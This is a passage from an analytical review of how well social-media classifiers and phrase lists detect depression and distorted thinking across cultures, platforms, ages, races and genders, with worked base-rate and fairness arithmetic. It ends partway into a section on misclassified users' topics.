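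*Gender and Cross-Cultural Differences in Social Media Disclosures of Mental Illness* (De Choudhury et al., 2017) compared Twitter users in India and South Africa who had disclosed mental illness or suicidal thoughts with similar users in the United States and the United Kingdom. As Loveys and colleagues summarise the results, the Indian and South African users expressed less sadness, anger and anxiety and more positive emotion. They also wrote less about their health and more about being ashamed of their illness. Their shame suggests that they were holding something back, and a classifier cannot detect what they left out of their posts.

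A dataset that keeps only a bilingual user's English posts may discard the ones that reveal most about the user's mood. *A Survey on Multilingual Mental Disorders Detection* cites evidence that non-native English speakers use their first language for more intimate disclosures, and that these posts are more negative than their English ones.

The evidence for different wording is also fairly strong. Pendse and colleagues studied 10,532 Indian, 3,370 Malaysian and 3,370 Filipino users of Talklife, an international support forum. These users wrote fewer clinical terms than a mostly Western comparison sample. The result held on a second forum, 7 Cups, with 6,055 Indian and 18,581 American users. Everyone in these samples had come to a support forum, so unwillingness to mention distress at all is a less likely explanation than it is on Twitter. The use of clinical language stayed constant over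 time, so contact with other users did not remove the difference.

Rai, Shelat and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast on Reddit in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Mental Health Expressions on Social Media*. They compared 1,200 users in India with 1,200 elsewhere, about 95% of them in Western countries, all of whom posted in mental-health forums. They matched the two groups on estimated age and gender. The Western users wrote more about symptoms, diagnoses and medication, while the Indian users wrote more about exams and family and more often asked for advice. First-person singular pronouns were about three times as strongly associated with the Western mental-health group, even though both groups wrote in forums where English dominates.

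Words such as "pain" and "sick" were less typical of the Indian users than of the Western ones, which is surprising because physical complaints are common among Indian patients. Rai and colleagues suggest that people on Reddit ask for advice without describing their symptoms. Two clinical psychologists working in India reviewed the 109 topics most typical of the Indian group, and 56% of the topics were recognised by at least one of them as common among patients. The Indian users were about 25 on average and mostly men, according to the program that estimated their gender, so they may differ from Indian patients as much as from Western Redditors.

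Word counts alone often cannot show whether groups differ in what they feel, in what they hold back, or in how many of their emotional words get counted. Loveys and colleagues compared 1,593 people who sought help for depression on 7 Cups: 1,093 White, 280 Asian or Pacific Islander, 128 Hispanic or Latino and 92 Black or African American. The Asian and Pacific Islander users used less negative language, which the researchers interpret as inhibition. But these users might instead have felt less negative emotion, or expressed it in words that LIWC does not count. The comparison was exploratory, without significance tests, and the researchers did not know where the users lived or how long their families had lived there.

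Collecting a symptom questionnaire alongside the posts would help show whether groups differ in mood or in how they express it. If two groups report equally low mood but only one seems to write about it, they differ in openness or wording. A reader who knows the culture could then look for distress in unfamiliar words, and examples of those words can be added to the classifier's training data. If people keep their distress out of their posts, a clinic or app would have to ask them about it directly.

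The same uncertainty applies to distortion classifiers, and the little evidence on them conflicts. Words such as "always" and "never" can be signs of all-or-nothing thinking. De Choudhury and colleagues found more of these words among the Indian and South African users on Twitter, while Rai and colleagues found them more typical of the Western users on Reddit. The platforms, years and dictionaries differed, so neither result shows which group's thinking is more absolute. A classifier that relied on these words could over-flag Indian users on one platform and miss them on the other.

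## What happens when one list of distorted phrases is applied to everyone?

Researchers can also look for distorted thinking without training a classifier, by deciding in advance which phrases mark a distortion and using a program to count them in anyone's writing. *Individuals with depression express more distorted thinking on social media* (Bathina et al., 2021) used 241 English phrases of one to five words. Members of the same team have since applied the list, or translations of it, to adults over 50, people contacting a suicide-prevention service and 14 million books. A fixed list can't pick up bias from a training set, but the counts may still differ between groups for reasons other than distorted thinking, such as topic or message length.

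### What the list counts

Ten specialists in CBT, three of them co-authors of the study, drew up the phrases and kept only those they all accepted. Each phrase marks at least one of 12 types of distortion. For example, "never" marks all-or-nothing thinking, "I am a" marks labelling (reducing a person to one harsh judgement), and "they will think" marks mind reading. The panel left out expressions about poor sleep or ill health, which might identify depressed people by topic alone.

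A tweet matches if it contains at least one of the phrases. For a group of users,

prevalence = tweets with at least one phrase / all tweets

and the prevalence ratio is one group's prevalence divided by another's.

The program looks only for the listed phrases, so "I am a" matches both "I am a failure" and "I am a nurse". Bathina et al. acknowledge that people often write "literally the worst" without thinking in a distorted way, and they warn against diagnosing anyone from such phrases.

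Harmless matches do little damage if they are equally common in both groups, but they can make the ratio between the groups look small. Suppose 15% of everyone's tweets match the list harmlessly, and another 4% of depressed users' tweets and 2% of other users' tweets match because of a real distortion. The totals are 19% and 17%, a ratio of only 1.12, even though real distortions are twice as common in depressed users' tweets.

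However, if harmless matches are more common in one group, they can create a difference between groups by themselves. This can happen simply because one group writes longer posts. If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of containing a listed phrase, a one-sentence post has a 10% chance of matching and a five-sentence post has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵).

### Depressed and random Twitter users

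Bathina et al. compared 1,035 users who had publicly reported a depression diagnosis (about 1.5 million tweets) with 7,349 random users whose accounts dated from the same years (about 6.8 million tweets). On average, 23.2% of a diagnosed user's tweets matched a phrase on the list, compared with 17.3% of a random user's. The gap is 0.56 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is usually considered medium-sized. If the shares in both groups followed bell curves of similar width, a diagnosed user would have a higher share than a random user in about 65% of pairs, rather than the 50% expected by chance.

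The prevalence ratio for all tweets pooled, which gives prolific users more weight, was only 1.13. Removing accounts that a program classed as organisations had lowered it from 1.19, the figure in an earlier version of the study, *Depressed individuals express more distorted thinking on social media* (Bathina, ten Thij and colleagues, 2020).

The ratio also varied widely by type. The last column leaves out every phrase with a first-person pronoun such as "I" or "my".

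| Type | Ratio, all phrases | Ratio without first-person phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Personalising | 2.08 | – |
| Emotional reasoning | 1.98 | 1.82 |
| Overgeneralising | 1.44 | 1.34 |
| Mental filtering | 1.30 | 1.19 (not significant) |
| Labelling | 1.21 | 1.09 |
| All-or-nothing thinking | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Mind reading | 1.05 (not significant) | 1.05 (not significant) |
| Catastrophising | 0.92 (not significant) | 0.92 (not significant) |
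| All 12 types | 1.13 | 1.11 |

The pronoun check matters because frequent use of "I" is itself a sign of depression in English. The overall ratio barely changed, so pronouns do not explain the whole result. But the check can't cover personalising, the type with the largest ratio, because every personalising phrase contains a first-person pronoun.

The researchers scored the emotional tone of the phrases and tweets with a program called VADER. It rated 75.9% of the phrases as neutral, and the two groups' tweets had nearly the same distribution of scores, so the list does not just pick out negative words.

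The researchers dealt with differences in topic mainly through the design of the list. They also removed every tweet containing "diagnos" or "depress", but did not compare tweets on the same subject. In the 2020 version, the phrases most typical of diagnosed users include "because of my", "all my fault" and "a burden", while those most typical of the random users include "we know", "he believes" and "they will not". The first set suits tweets about one's own life, and the second would fit tweets about politics or the news. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from what they write about.

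The gap appeared among both men and women and in all four age groups. It was largest among users aged 18 or under (d = 0.71) and smallest among those aged 40 or over (d = 0.30). The ages are rough estimates because the program that produced them had a macro F1 of only 0.425.

### Weaker links in other groups

In *Anxiety and Depression are Associated with More Distorted Thinking on Social Media* (2025), Rutter, Edinger and colleagues tested whether people with more severe symptoms use more of the phrases. They gave American Twitter users a questionnaire and counted the phrases in 999,859 tweets by 537 of them. The share of a person's tweets that contained a phrase had a rank correlation of 0.079 with PHQ-9 depression scores and 0.085 with anxiety scores, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Both links were statistically significant, but the PHQ-9 correlation accounts for only about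 0.6% of the variation in how people rank on depression scores.

The researchers had recruited people to match the American population by age, gender, race and ethnicity. They asked 3,472 people for a Twitter username, and 1,377 gave one. After the researchers removed incomplete surveys, unusable accounts and likely bots, 69% of the remaining participants were women. The sample included 64 Black and 30 Asian participants, but the researchers did not report results by race.

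In *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression*, Rutter, Edinger and colleagues (2026) did not find this link among adults aged 50 or over. They recruited 688 Reddit users and 210 users of Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter. About three-quarters of each group had been diagnosed with depression at some time. On Reddit, the correlation between a diagnosis and the share of matching posts was 0.02. On Bluesky it was −0.17, meaning that people with a diagnosis tended to use the phrases less. That correlation was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for age and sex. Current symptoms, measured with the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts, were not significantly linked to the phrases on either platform.

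The list may still work for older people. The participants were about 57 on average and had been diagnosed in their mid-thirties, so many may have been well when they wrote their posts. The questionnaire covered only the previous two weeks, while the posts could be years old. The samples were also small. If the true correlation were only 0.08, as in the Twitter survey, a study of 688 people would miss it almost half the time, and one of 210 people about four times in five. Still, clinics have no good evidence for using the list to find depression in this age group.

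The largest differences come from a Dutch suicide-prevention service. In *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service*, ten Thij, Mérelle and colleagues (2026) searched 71,148 chats for 265 Dutch phrases translated from the English list. They found these phrases in 22.2% of help seekers' messages and 13.8% of counsellors'. Personalising phrases were 20 times as common among help seekers as among counsellors, and emotional-reasoning phrases were nearly eight times as common.

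Part of this difference must come from the two roles in the conversation. The personalising phrases include the Dutch for "because I" and "my fault", which a counsellor has little reason to write, since the chat is about the other person. The researchers cite the earlier Twitter check to argue that pronouns are unlikely to explain the difference, but that check could not include personalising.

On average, 19.2% of a Dutch Twitter user's posts matched the list, as did 20.8% of sentences from Dutch websites. Help seekers were therefore only slightly above the level of ordinary Dutch writing, while counsellors were far below it. These figures hardly support the study's description of the help seekers' level as "exceptionally high". The study's table gives the gap between help seekers and Twitter users as d = 0.031, but the averages and standard deviations in the text imply about 0.3, so the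 decimal point is probably misplaced.

Translation adds another problem. The Dutch list includes *alleen* ("only") as a sign of all-or-nothing thinking, but the word also means "alone", so someone who tells a counsellor that she is alone adds to the count of distortions.

| People | Compared with | Size of the link |
|---|---|---|
| 1,035 Twitter users reporting a diagnosis | 7,349 random users | d = 0.56 |
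| 537 surveyed Twitter users | Their PHQ-9 scores | Correlation 0.08 |
| 688 Reddit users aged 50 or over | Diagnosis, ever or never | Correlation 0.02 (not significant) |
| 210 Bluesky users aged 50 or over | Diagnosis, ever or never | Correlation −0.17 (not significant after controls) |
| Help seekers in 71,148 Dutch chats | Their counsellors | d = 0.94 |
| The same help seekers | 4,829 Dutch Twitter users | d of about 0.3 |

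### A surge in 14 million books

Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021), in *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, asked whether whole societies can become more depressed. They applied the English list, and Spanish and German versions of it, to Google's counts of phrases in more than 14 million books. For each phrase and year, they divided the number of occurrences by the number of sentences, which they estimated from punctuation marks. They then converted this rate into a z-score:

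z = (rate in that year − average rate since 1895) / standard deviation of the yearly rates

Z-scores put a common word such as "never" on the same scale as a rare phrase such as "they will not believe". But they do not show how large a change is in absolute terms, because a small rise in a phrase whose frequency is very steady produces a high score.

The phrases became less common in American books for most of the twentieth century, reached a low in 1978 and then rose to almost two standard deviations above earlier levels. The rise began in 1984 in Spanish books and in 2007 in German ones. Bollen and colleagues mentioned inequality, the 2007 recession and social media as possible causes, but called this speculation. German books also had peaks around the two world wars, which the researchers took as a sign that the list detects real distress, although war also changes which books people publish.

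Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald (2021), in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions*, replied that the apparent surge came from a change in the collection of books. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) summarises Schmidt's earlier version of the argument on Twitter. Google scanned older books in libraries but got newer ones through agreements with publishers, and the share of fiction rose sharply around 2000. Novels contain many phrases about personal experience, such as "everyone thinks" and "still feels". The newer books also include many reprints of old ones, and the words "thou", "thy" and "thee" spiked around 2016 even though people had not started using them again in speech.

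In their original paper, Bollen and colleagues had considered the mix of books in the collection. They cited Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, which warns against treating trends in the collection as trends in culture. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* also pointed to a growing share of technical writing, which Bollen and colleagues reasoned would lower their counts. But they used a version Google released in 2020, five years after that analysis. Schmidt remarked that the new version, unlike its predecessors, seemed to have almost no documentation, according to a post quoted in New Savanna's *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* (2021).

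### How a change of mix imitates a change of mind

If a share f of the sentences comes from fiction, the overall prevalence is

P = f × P(fiction) + (1 − f) × P(non-fiction)

Suppose the phrases appear in 30% of fiction sentences and 15% of non-fiction sentences. If fiction grows from 20% to half of the collection, the overall prevalence rises by a quarter, from 18% to 22.5%, even though neither group of writers uses the phrases more often.

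In their reply, *A robust surge of cognitive distortions in historical language* (2021), Bollen and colleagues accepted that the growth of fiction raises the count of these phrases, which were about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. But they estimated that this growth would have raised the count by only 16% between 1980 and 2019, much less than the rise they had found.

They also pointed to their null model, which compared the distortion phrases with 10,000 sets of 241 random phrases, drawn from the same books with the same mix of lengths. The distortion phrases had risen well above these sets. This is good evidence against a general bias towards recent language, but weaker evidence against a shift to fiction, because the random phrases come from every kind of book, including legal and technical ones, and many become rarer as the share of fiction grows. A better comparison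 would use phrases that are as typical of fiction as those on the list but unrelated to distorted thinking, such as "her hair".

The reply's most direct test subtracted the counts for Google's fiction collection from those for English as a whole, and the curve hardly changed. If that collection is reasonably complete, the growth of fiction cannot explain most of the English surge. The test does not rule out other changes in the mix of books, such as a shift within non-fiction from technical manuals to memoirs and self-help. The reply does not describe a similar test for Spanish or German.

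*Devolution of language?* (The Panda's Thumb, 2022) describes a later paper by some of the same researchers that lends the finding some support. They tracked different words and found a shift from rational towards emotional language in fiction, non-fiction and *New York Times* articles. The language of print has probably become more personal, but a newspaper's language can also change because it runs more opinion pieces and personal essays. None of this shows that writers have become more prone to distorted thinking.

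The same arithmetic applies to two groups of people at one time. Suppose the phrases appear in 30% of tweets about the writer's own life and 15% of other tweets, whoever writes them. If diagnosed users devote 60% of their tweets to their own lives and random users 40%, the phrases will appear in 24% of diagnosed users' tweets and 21% of random users' tweets. The ratio is 1.14, almost exactly what Bathina et al. found, without any difference in how the two groups think. These figures are invented, and the real gap may well reflect distorted thinking. Comparing only tweets on the same subject would help to show whether it does.

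Human readers would also have to judge a sample of the matches. Rutter and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had tested the list against human coding of the tweets, and in April 2026 ten Thij and colleagues still described a comparison with human annotations as future work. Without that comparison, researchers can't say how often a match is a real distortion, or whether that rate is the same for pensioners and teenagers.

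## Does a classifier trained on online text work on patients?

Researchers can test whether a classifier trained on online text would work in a clinic by training it on proxy labels and then running it on clinically diagnosed patients. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) did this for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*.

The researchers trained three classifiers on Twitter users from 2014, each with a different proxy label. The first counted everyone who followed a schizophrenia support organisation as a case. The second counted people who had announced a diagnosis, and the third counted only those whose announcements two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading the surrounding tweets. A fourth classifier learned from the posts of diagnosed patients and healthy volunteers. They then tested all four on 20 other patients and nine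 other volunteers.

The table gives each classifier's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. In cross-validation, researchers repeatedly train on most of a dataset and test on the rest.

| Training cases | Cases / controls | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, test patients | Patients found (of 20) | Healthy people flagged (of 9) |
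|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the organisation | 861 / 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| People announcing a diagnosis | 412 / 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Announcements judged genuine | 153 / 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 68 / 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The classifier with the best score in cross-validation did worst on patients. The three proxy-trained classifiers were correct for 21%, 48% and 55% of the 29 people, while flagging all of them would have been correct for about 69%.

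An AUC of 0.20 is well below chance, meaning the follower classifier usually rated patients as less likely to have schizophrenia than volunteers. The terms it most strongly associated with schizophrenia included "mental health", "illness" and "stigma", which patients seldom used but which suit the carers, professionals and charities who also follow such an account. It also associated swearing with health, so it missed a patient who swore a lot. It wrongly flagged a volunteer whose posts included a joke about taking a "mental screenshot" of some notes.

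The test included so few people that these figures are uncertain. A standard approximation gives a range of about 0.3 to 0.7 for the AUC of 0.51, and about 0.7 to nearly 1 for the AUC of 0.82. The advantage of training on patients is probably real, but its size is unclear, and it may differ for depression.

### Patients or platform?

The proxy datasets differed from the test data in source as well as labels. They came from public Twitter accounts, while 99% of the posts by patients and volunteers came from Facebook, and most of the patients' accounts were private. The patient-trained classifier had an advantage because the researchers had recruited the people in its training and test data in the same way.

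Ernala and colleagues tried to rule out a platform effect by comparing the words people used on Facebook and Twitter. On a scale where 1 means the same overall pattern of meaning, the patients' posts on the two sites scored 0.98, but the healthy volunteers' scored only 0.84. On a similar measure, the followers' tweets and the patients' posts scored 0.91, which the researchers took as evidence that the proxy data differed from the patients' writing. By these scores, the volunteers' writing differed more between platforms than the followers' writing did from the patients'.

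All three proxy datasets came from Twitter in the same year, but classifiers trained on them had AUCs ranging from 0.20 to 0.51 on patients, and the largest dataset gave the lowest AUC. Platform therefore cannot explain everything, and the choice of proxy label probably accounts for much of that range.

Other studies show that changing platforms alone makes classifiers perform worse. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained depression classifiers on some platforms, tested them on others and found a substantial loss in performance. They also found confounding factors in the datasets that can make a classifier look better than it is. *Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data* (2022), by researchers from the same university and hospital as Ernala and colleagues, reports that models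 for predicting hospital admission did not generalize between platforms either.

Newer language models have not removed the problem. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* (2026) compared depression classifiers and found that MentalBERT, a language model adapted to mental-health text, performed best, with an F1 of 0.92. Performance still dropped consistently when classifiers were tested outside the domain they were trained on.

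Even when the labels come from a questionnaire, language that indicates depression on one platform may not indicate it on another. Seabrook, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics*, collected PHQ-9 scores and counts of emotion words through a mood-tracking app. Among 29 Facebook users, those whose use of negative words swung more from one post to the next had higher depression scores (a rank correlation of 0.44). Among 49 Twitter users, those whose use of negative words varied more overall had lower scores (−0.34). The two measures are slightly different and the samples are very small, so the contrast needs to be tested in a larger study.

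Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues propose requiring a language-based measure of depression to work in a domain it was not trained on. A classifier can score well in its own domain by picking up traits that correlate with depression there, such as gender or low income. They call transfer a necessary but not sufficient test, since a confound may be present in both domains.

Reviews do not always require such a test. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis, includes only studies that evaluated a model on an "external sample", but it counts cross-validation as such an evaluation. The follower classifier, which had an AUC of 0.95, would have met that standard.

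### How labels and words age

A diagnosis that someone announced in 2013 may be weak evidence of how they felt in 2020. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) collected later tweets by the people in a widely used Twitter dataset from 2015. An annotator read up to 30 tweets per person from each of three periods, drawn from those that contributed most to a classifier's prediction of depression.

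| Period | Users labelled depressed who showed some evidence of it | AUC of a classifier trained and tested in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 164 of 215 (76%) | 0.71 |
| 2015–2018 | 49 of 107 (about 45%) | 0.66 |
| 2018–2021 | 31 of 79 (39%) | 0.68 |

The percentages are rough because annotators agreed only moderately on what counted as evidence of depression. The annotator also saw some evidence in 15 of 83 controls from the first period. Still, the evidence among people labelled depressed fell by almost half, while the AUC barely changed. If the classifiers had been detecting current depression, the AUC should have fallen much further.

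Harrigian and Dredze suspect that the classifiers partly recognise lasting traits of people who disclose a diagnosis. The depressed group contained many fan accounts for singers such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and the control group contained an unusual number of daily horoscopes. They filtered out these obvious cues before measuring the AUCs, but subtler ones remained. People in the depressed group often wrote about sex, drug use and family conflict, subjects that most people avoid in public. A classifier that relies on such openness would tend to miss depressed patients who don't discuss these subjects publicly.

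Collecting new posts doesn't solve the problem if the labels are old. Classifiers trained on the 2018–2021 tweets scored only 0.65 on data from the original period, when the labels were newest. Harrigian and Dredze recommend recording the date of each diagnosis so that researchers can choose posts from around that time.

The language itself seems to have changed less in this dataset. A classifier trained on tweets from 2012–2015 reached 0.69 on tweets from 2018–2021, about the same as one trained on the later tweets. But the researchers had removed tweets containing mental-health terms, which may have changed more than other words. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) traced "mental health" and "mental illness" through two large text collections and concluded that both concepts had become broader and more closely tied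 to problems and pathology. A classifier trained on older text may give "my mental health" too much weight now that people use the phrase about a stressful week at work.

### Distortion classifiers and patients

Lybarger, Tauscher and colleagues came closest to a clinical test of a distortion classifier. Their programs identified distortions in patients' text messages about as well as a second trained annotator did. But the programs were also trained on patients' messages, so their scores do not show how well a classifier trained on TherapistQA or crowdworkers' sentences would do with the same patients.

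Detection in the text messages improved when the classifier also received the preceding messages. This suggests one obstacle for a classifier trained on isolated thoughts, such as those in PatternReframe, because it cannot learn how earlier messages change the meaning of a later one. Sage and colleagues also note that text written by GPT-4 carries over poorly to real users' language.

In *Linking Language-based Distortion Detection to Mental Health Outcomes*, Varadarajan, Lahnala and colleagues (2025) trained two distortion detectors on online text, one on TherapistQA and the other on TherapistQA and Thinking Trap together. They then ran both on transcripts of interviews with 536 psychiatric outpatients, whom clinicians had rated on seven groups of symptoms.

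The more sentences the TherapistQA detector flagged, the more severe the clinicians' ratings tended to be. The correlations ranged from 0.16 for thought disorder to 0.35 for disinhibition (acting on impulse). For internalising problems, which include depression and anxiety, the correlation was 0.34, so the flags account for about 12% of the variation in those ratings. The flags are therefore related to illness, but not specifically to depression.

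The study could not measure how often a detector was right about individual sentences, because nobody labelled the patients' sentences for distortions. Interviews averaged 8,217 words, or roughly 700 segments of about 12 words each. The TherapistQA detector flagged 11.4% of segments, or about 80 per interview. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of the undistorted segments, more than 30 of those 80 flags would be false.

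The choice of training data also changed which group seemed to have more distorted thinking. Varadarajan and colleagues ran the same detectors on diary entries by 587 American service-industry workers in a study of unhealthy drinking. The detector trained on TherapistQA alone flagged 15.0% of the workers' sentences and 11.4% of the patients'. Adding Thinking Trap to the training data changed these figures to 8.5% for the workers and 9.8% for the patients. The workers were answering a written question about their feelings and the patients were speaking in an interview, so neither difference necessarily reflects how they think.

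Researchers who want to run a better test have little suitable text. Puspo and colleagues reviewed 45 datasets from outside social media, and about 48% of the clinical ones consist of interviews and 39% of health records. Clinicians write the health records, so these cannot be used to test a program meant for patients' own words. Two sets of Chinese clinical interviews are public, and researchers who sign an agreement can obtain some English material, including messages from a telemedicine platform with PHQ-9 scores. But these datasets are labeled for depression and anxiety, so someone would still have to annotate the distortions.

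### Tools in use

Researchers mostly describe the clinical use of distortion classifiers as a future possibility. Dror Ben-Zeev, a co-author of the text-message study, told Medical Xpress (2022) that a therapist might one day receive a note that a patient was catastrophising, much as doctors receive a heart rate. In 2025, Varadarajan and colleagues still wrote of potential uses and said that such programs should assist clinicians rather than replace them. They also cited a 2024 chat system that guides people through cognitive restructuring, built by the team behind Thinking Trap, whose small dataset is public.

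According to Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), designers of phone-based health programs often use models trained on social media because text messages are difficult and expensive to collect. A clinic may therefore buy a tool trained on Facebook posts and use it to analyze patients' messages.

MoodPrism, the app Seabrook and colleagues used, was a simpler tool that did reach the public. It counted emotion words from the LIWC dictionary, to which the researchers had added emojis and internet slang, and had no training set for depression. Of the 1,518 people who downloaded it between April 2016 and May 2017, only 223 (15%) let it read their social-media posts, and 78 of those had enough data for the study. The app uploaded the word counts and deleted the posts, which protected users' privacy but meant nobody could check whether a "negative" word had been a joke.

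### When most alarms are false

A classifier that works as well on patients as on its test set can still produce mostly false alarms, because test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of cases than a clinic or an app would see. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of people with depression (its sensitivity, or recall) and 80% of people without it (its specificity). The table shows its results for 1,000 people.

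| | Half are cases | One in ten | One in fifty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases correctly flagged | 400 | 80 | 16 |
| Non-cases wrongly flagged | 100 | 180 | 196 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 80% | 31% | 8% |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

With prevalence p, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

precision = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

At a prevalence of one in ten, there are nine non-cases for every case, so even a modest false positive rate produces more false alarms than true ones. At the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise to about 91% for half of the alarms to be correct.

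The same arithmetic applies to the classifier that Ernala and colleagues trained on patients' data. Of the 15 people it flagged, 14 were patients, but so were 20 of the 29 people in the test. If only one person in ten were a patient and the error rates stayed the same, about 41% of the people it flagged would be patients.

Prevalence can also differ between groups. If 15% of one group and 5% of another are depressed, the classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity in both satisfies equalised odds, but 41% of the people it flags in the first group are depressed, compared with only 17% in the second.

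A classifier can also perform worse for one group because its false positive rate is higher there. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups take the screening, and 10% of each group are depressed. The classifier detects 80% of the depressed people in each group, but it wrongly flags 10% of the people without depression in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
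| Cases correctly flagged | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Non-cases wrongly flagged | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 23% | 31% |

The combined figures don't show this difference, because they are exactly those of a classifier with 80% sensitivity and specificity. Group B receives three-quarters of the false alarms. A false alarm may mean an unnecessary appointment, a worrying message or a note in a medical record. If clinicians notice that most flags for group B are wrong and start to ignore them, the 80 people in that group who are depressed may go without help.

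## Do error rates differ by race and gender?

The direct evidence on race and gender comes from depression classifiers. No study of distortion classifiers appears to report error rates by race or gender. Shickel and colleagues give scores for each type of distortion, and Anikejeva and Sirts compare how often posts were flagged in different diagnostic groups. Few distortion datasets record enough about their writers to compare errors by race or gender.

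### Four groups in two Twitter datasets

Aguirre and colleagues found no earlier study that measured how a depression classifier's performance varied by race and gender. They used two Twitter datasets in which the depressed users had announced a diagnosis. CLPsych contains 475 depressed users and 475 controls, with up to 3,000 tweets each. Multitask contains 1,400 of each, with longer tweet histories. The two datasets share 110 people.

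Neither dataset records race, so the researchers used a program that infers it from the words in a person's tweets, and a similar program for gender. In tests, the programs were right 82.3% and 83.3% of the time, respectively. To reduce these errors, the researchers kept only users whose most likely group had a probability above 95%. This filter tends to remove Black users whose tweets contain few of the words that the program associates with Black users, so the results mostly describe people whose writing is typical of their group by the program's measure.

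The researchers also tried two other ways of assigning people to groups. One inferred race and gender from half of a user's tweets and depression from the other half. The other used the names of 622 CLPsych users. People of colour still tended to get worse results, but the gap was largest with the 95% filter, which produced the main figures.

The training portion of CLPsych has no Hispanic men. Both datasets over-represented white users and women. Women were over-represented even after the researchers accounted for surveys that found depression almost twice as common among women as among men. There were so few Asian, Black and Hispanic users that the researchers combined them into one category, people of colour, so the results can't show whether a classifier's error rates differ between Black women and Asian women.

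The classifier was a logistic regression model that used word counts, LIWC categories, topics and word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning). Aguirre and colleagues trained it 100 times on random resamples of each dataset and averaged the F1 scores.

| Group | CLPsych | Multitask |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 |
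| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Women of colour have the lowest score in CLPsych and the highest in Multitask, while men of colour score near the top in CLPsych and lowest in Multitask. Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the classifiers perform worse on people of colour in general. That is true of the average across women and men, but in each dataset the classifier performed about as well on one of those two groups as on White users, or better. The reversal looks more like the effect of a few unusual users in each dataset than of a stable difference in how women or men of colour write about depression. A clinic could not use the table to predict which of its patients a new classifier would work poorly for.

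The published margins of error are narrow, such as ±0.013 around the score of 0.41 for women of colour. But they appear to describe how much the average would change if the researchers repeated the 100 rounds of training. Replacing the few women of colour in the dataset with others might change the score much more. Aguirre and colleagues warn that the small numbers limit the reliability of their analysis.

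F1 scores are also hard to compare between groups because they depend on the share of each group that is depressed. That share may well differ between the racial groups here, since the compilers did not match controls to cases by race.

The make-up of the groups probably does not explain the whole gap, because Aguirre and colleagues also found differences in the error rates themselves. The average difference between pairs of groups was 0.21 in CLPsych and 0.13 in Multitask, where equalised odds would give 0. These averages are somewhat inflated because they count every difference as positive, so chance differences in small groups cannot cancel out.

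### What balancing the groups changed

Aguirre and colleagues then tested whether the gap came from a shortage of data. They trained classifiers on equal numbers of CLPsych users from each group and gradually added more. Scores rose for every group. They kept rising for the smaller groups even after those groups had run out of users and only the larger ones were growing, so some of what a classifier learns from White users also applies to others. But when every group had the same number of users, errors were still more common among people of colour.

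In a second experiment, the researchers changed the proportions of the groups in Multitask. One version matched the American Twitter population, adjusted for each group's rate of depression in a national survey. Another had equal numbers from each group.

| Group | Original | Matched to the survey | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
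| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Average difference in error rates | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

With equal numbers from each group, the gap in scores between White men and men of colour shrank from 0.38 to 0.20, mostly because White men's score fell by 0.15. The score for men of colour rose by only 0.03, which is within the reported margins of error, and the score for women of colour fell by 0.09. The average difference in error rates barely changed. Only the fairness measure based on equal opportunity improved clearly, from 0.18 to 0.12, although Aguirre and colleagues describe a considerable improvement on both of their measures.

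The version matched to the survey helped men of colour more, raising their score by 0.11, but it lowered the scores for White men and women by 0.09 each. A version based on a different survey gave nearly the same result. The losses in the other groups do not help men of colour. They probably came from smaller training sets, since balancing the groups in a fixed dataset usually means discarding people from the larger groups.

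Balancing also had uneven effects in a more recent study. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* describes tests of several language models on a multilingual depression dataset, which the researchers balanced by age, by gender or by both. In English, balancing by age considerably improved two models, but balancing by both made most models worse. In Spanish, a GPT model did best on the unbalanced data. Percentages such as 71.88 and 65.63 match 23 and 21 correct answers out of 32, so the test sets may have been too small to show which kind of balancing works.

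### Boy bands and dialect

In *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, Aguirre and Dredze (2021) examined what misclassified people write about. They sorted the words in the same two datasets into topics, then calculated how much of the writing for each topic and group came from users the classifier got wrong.

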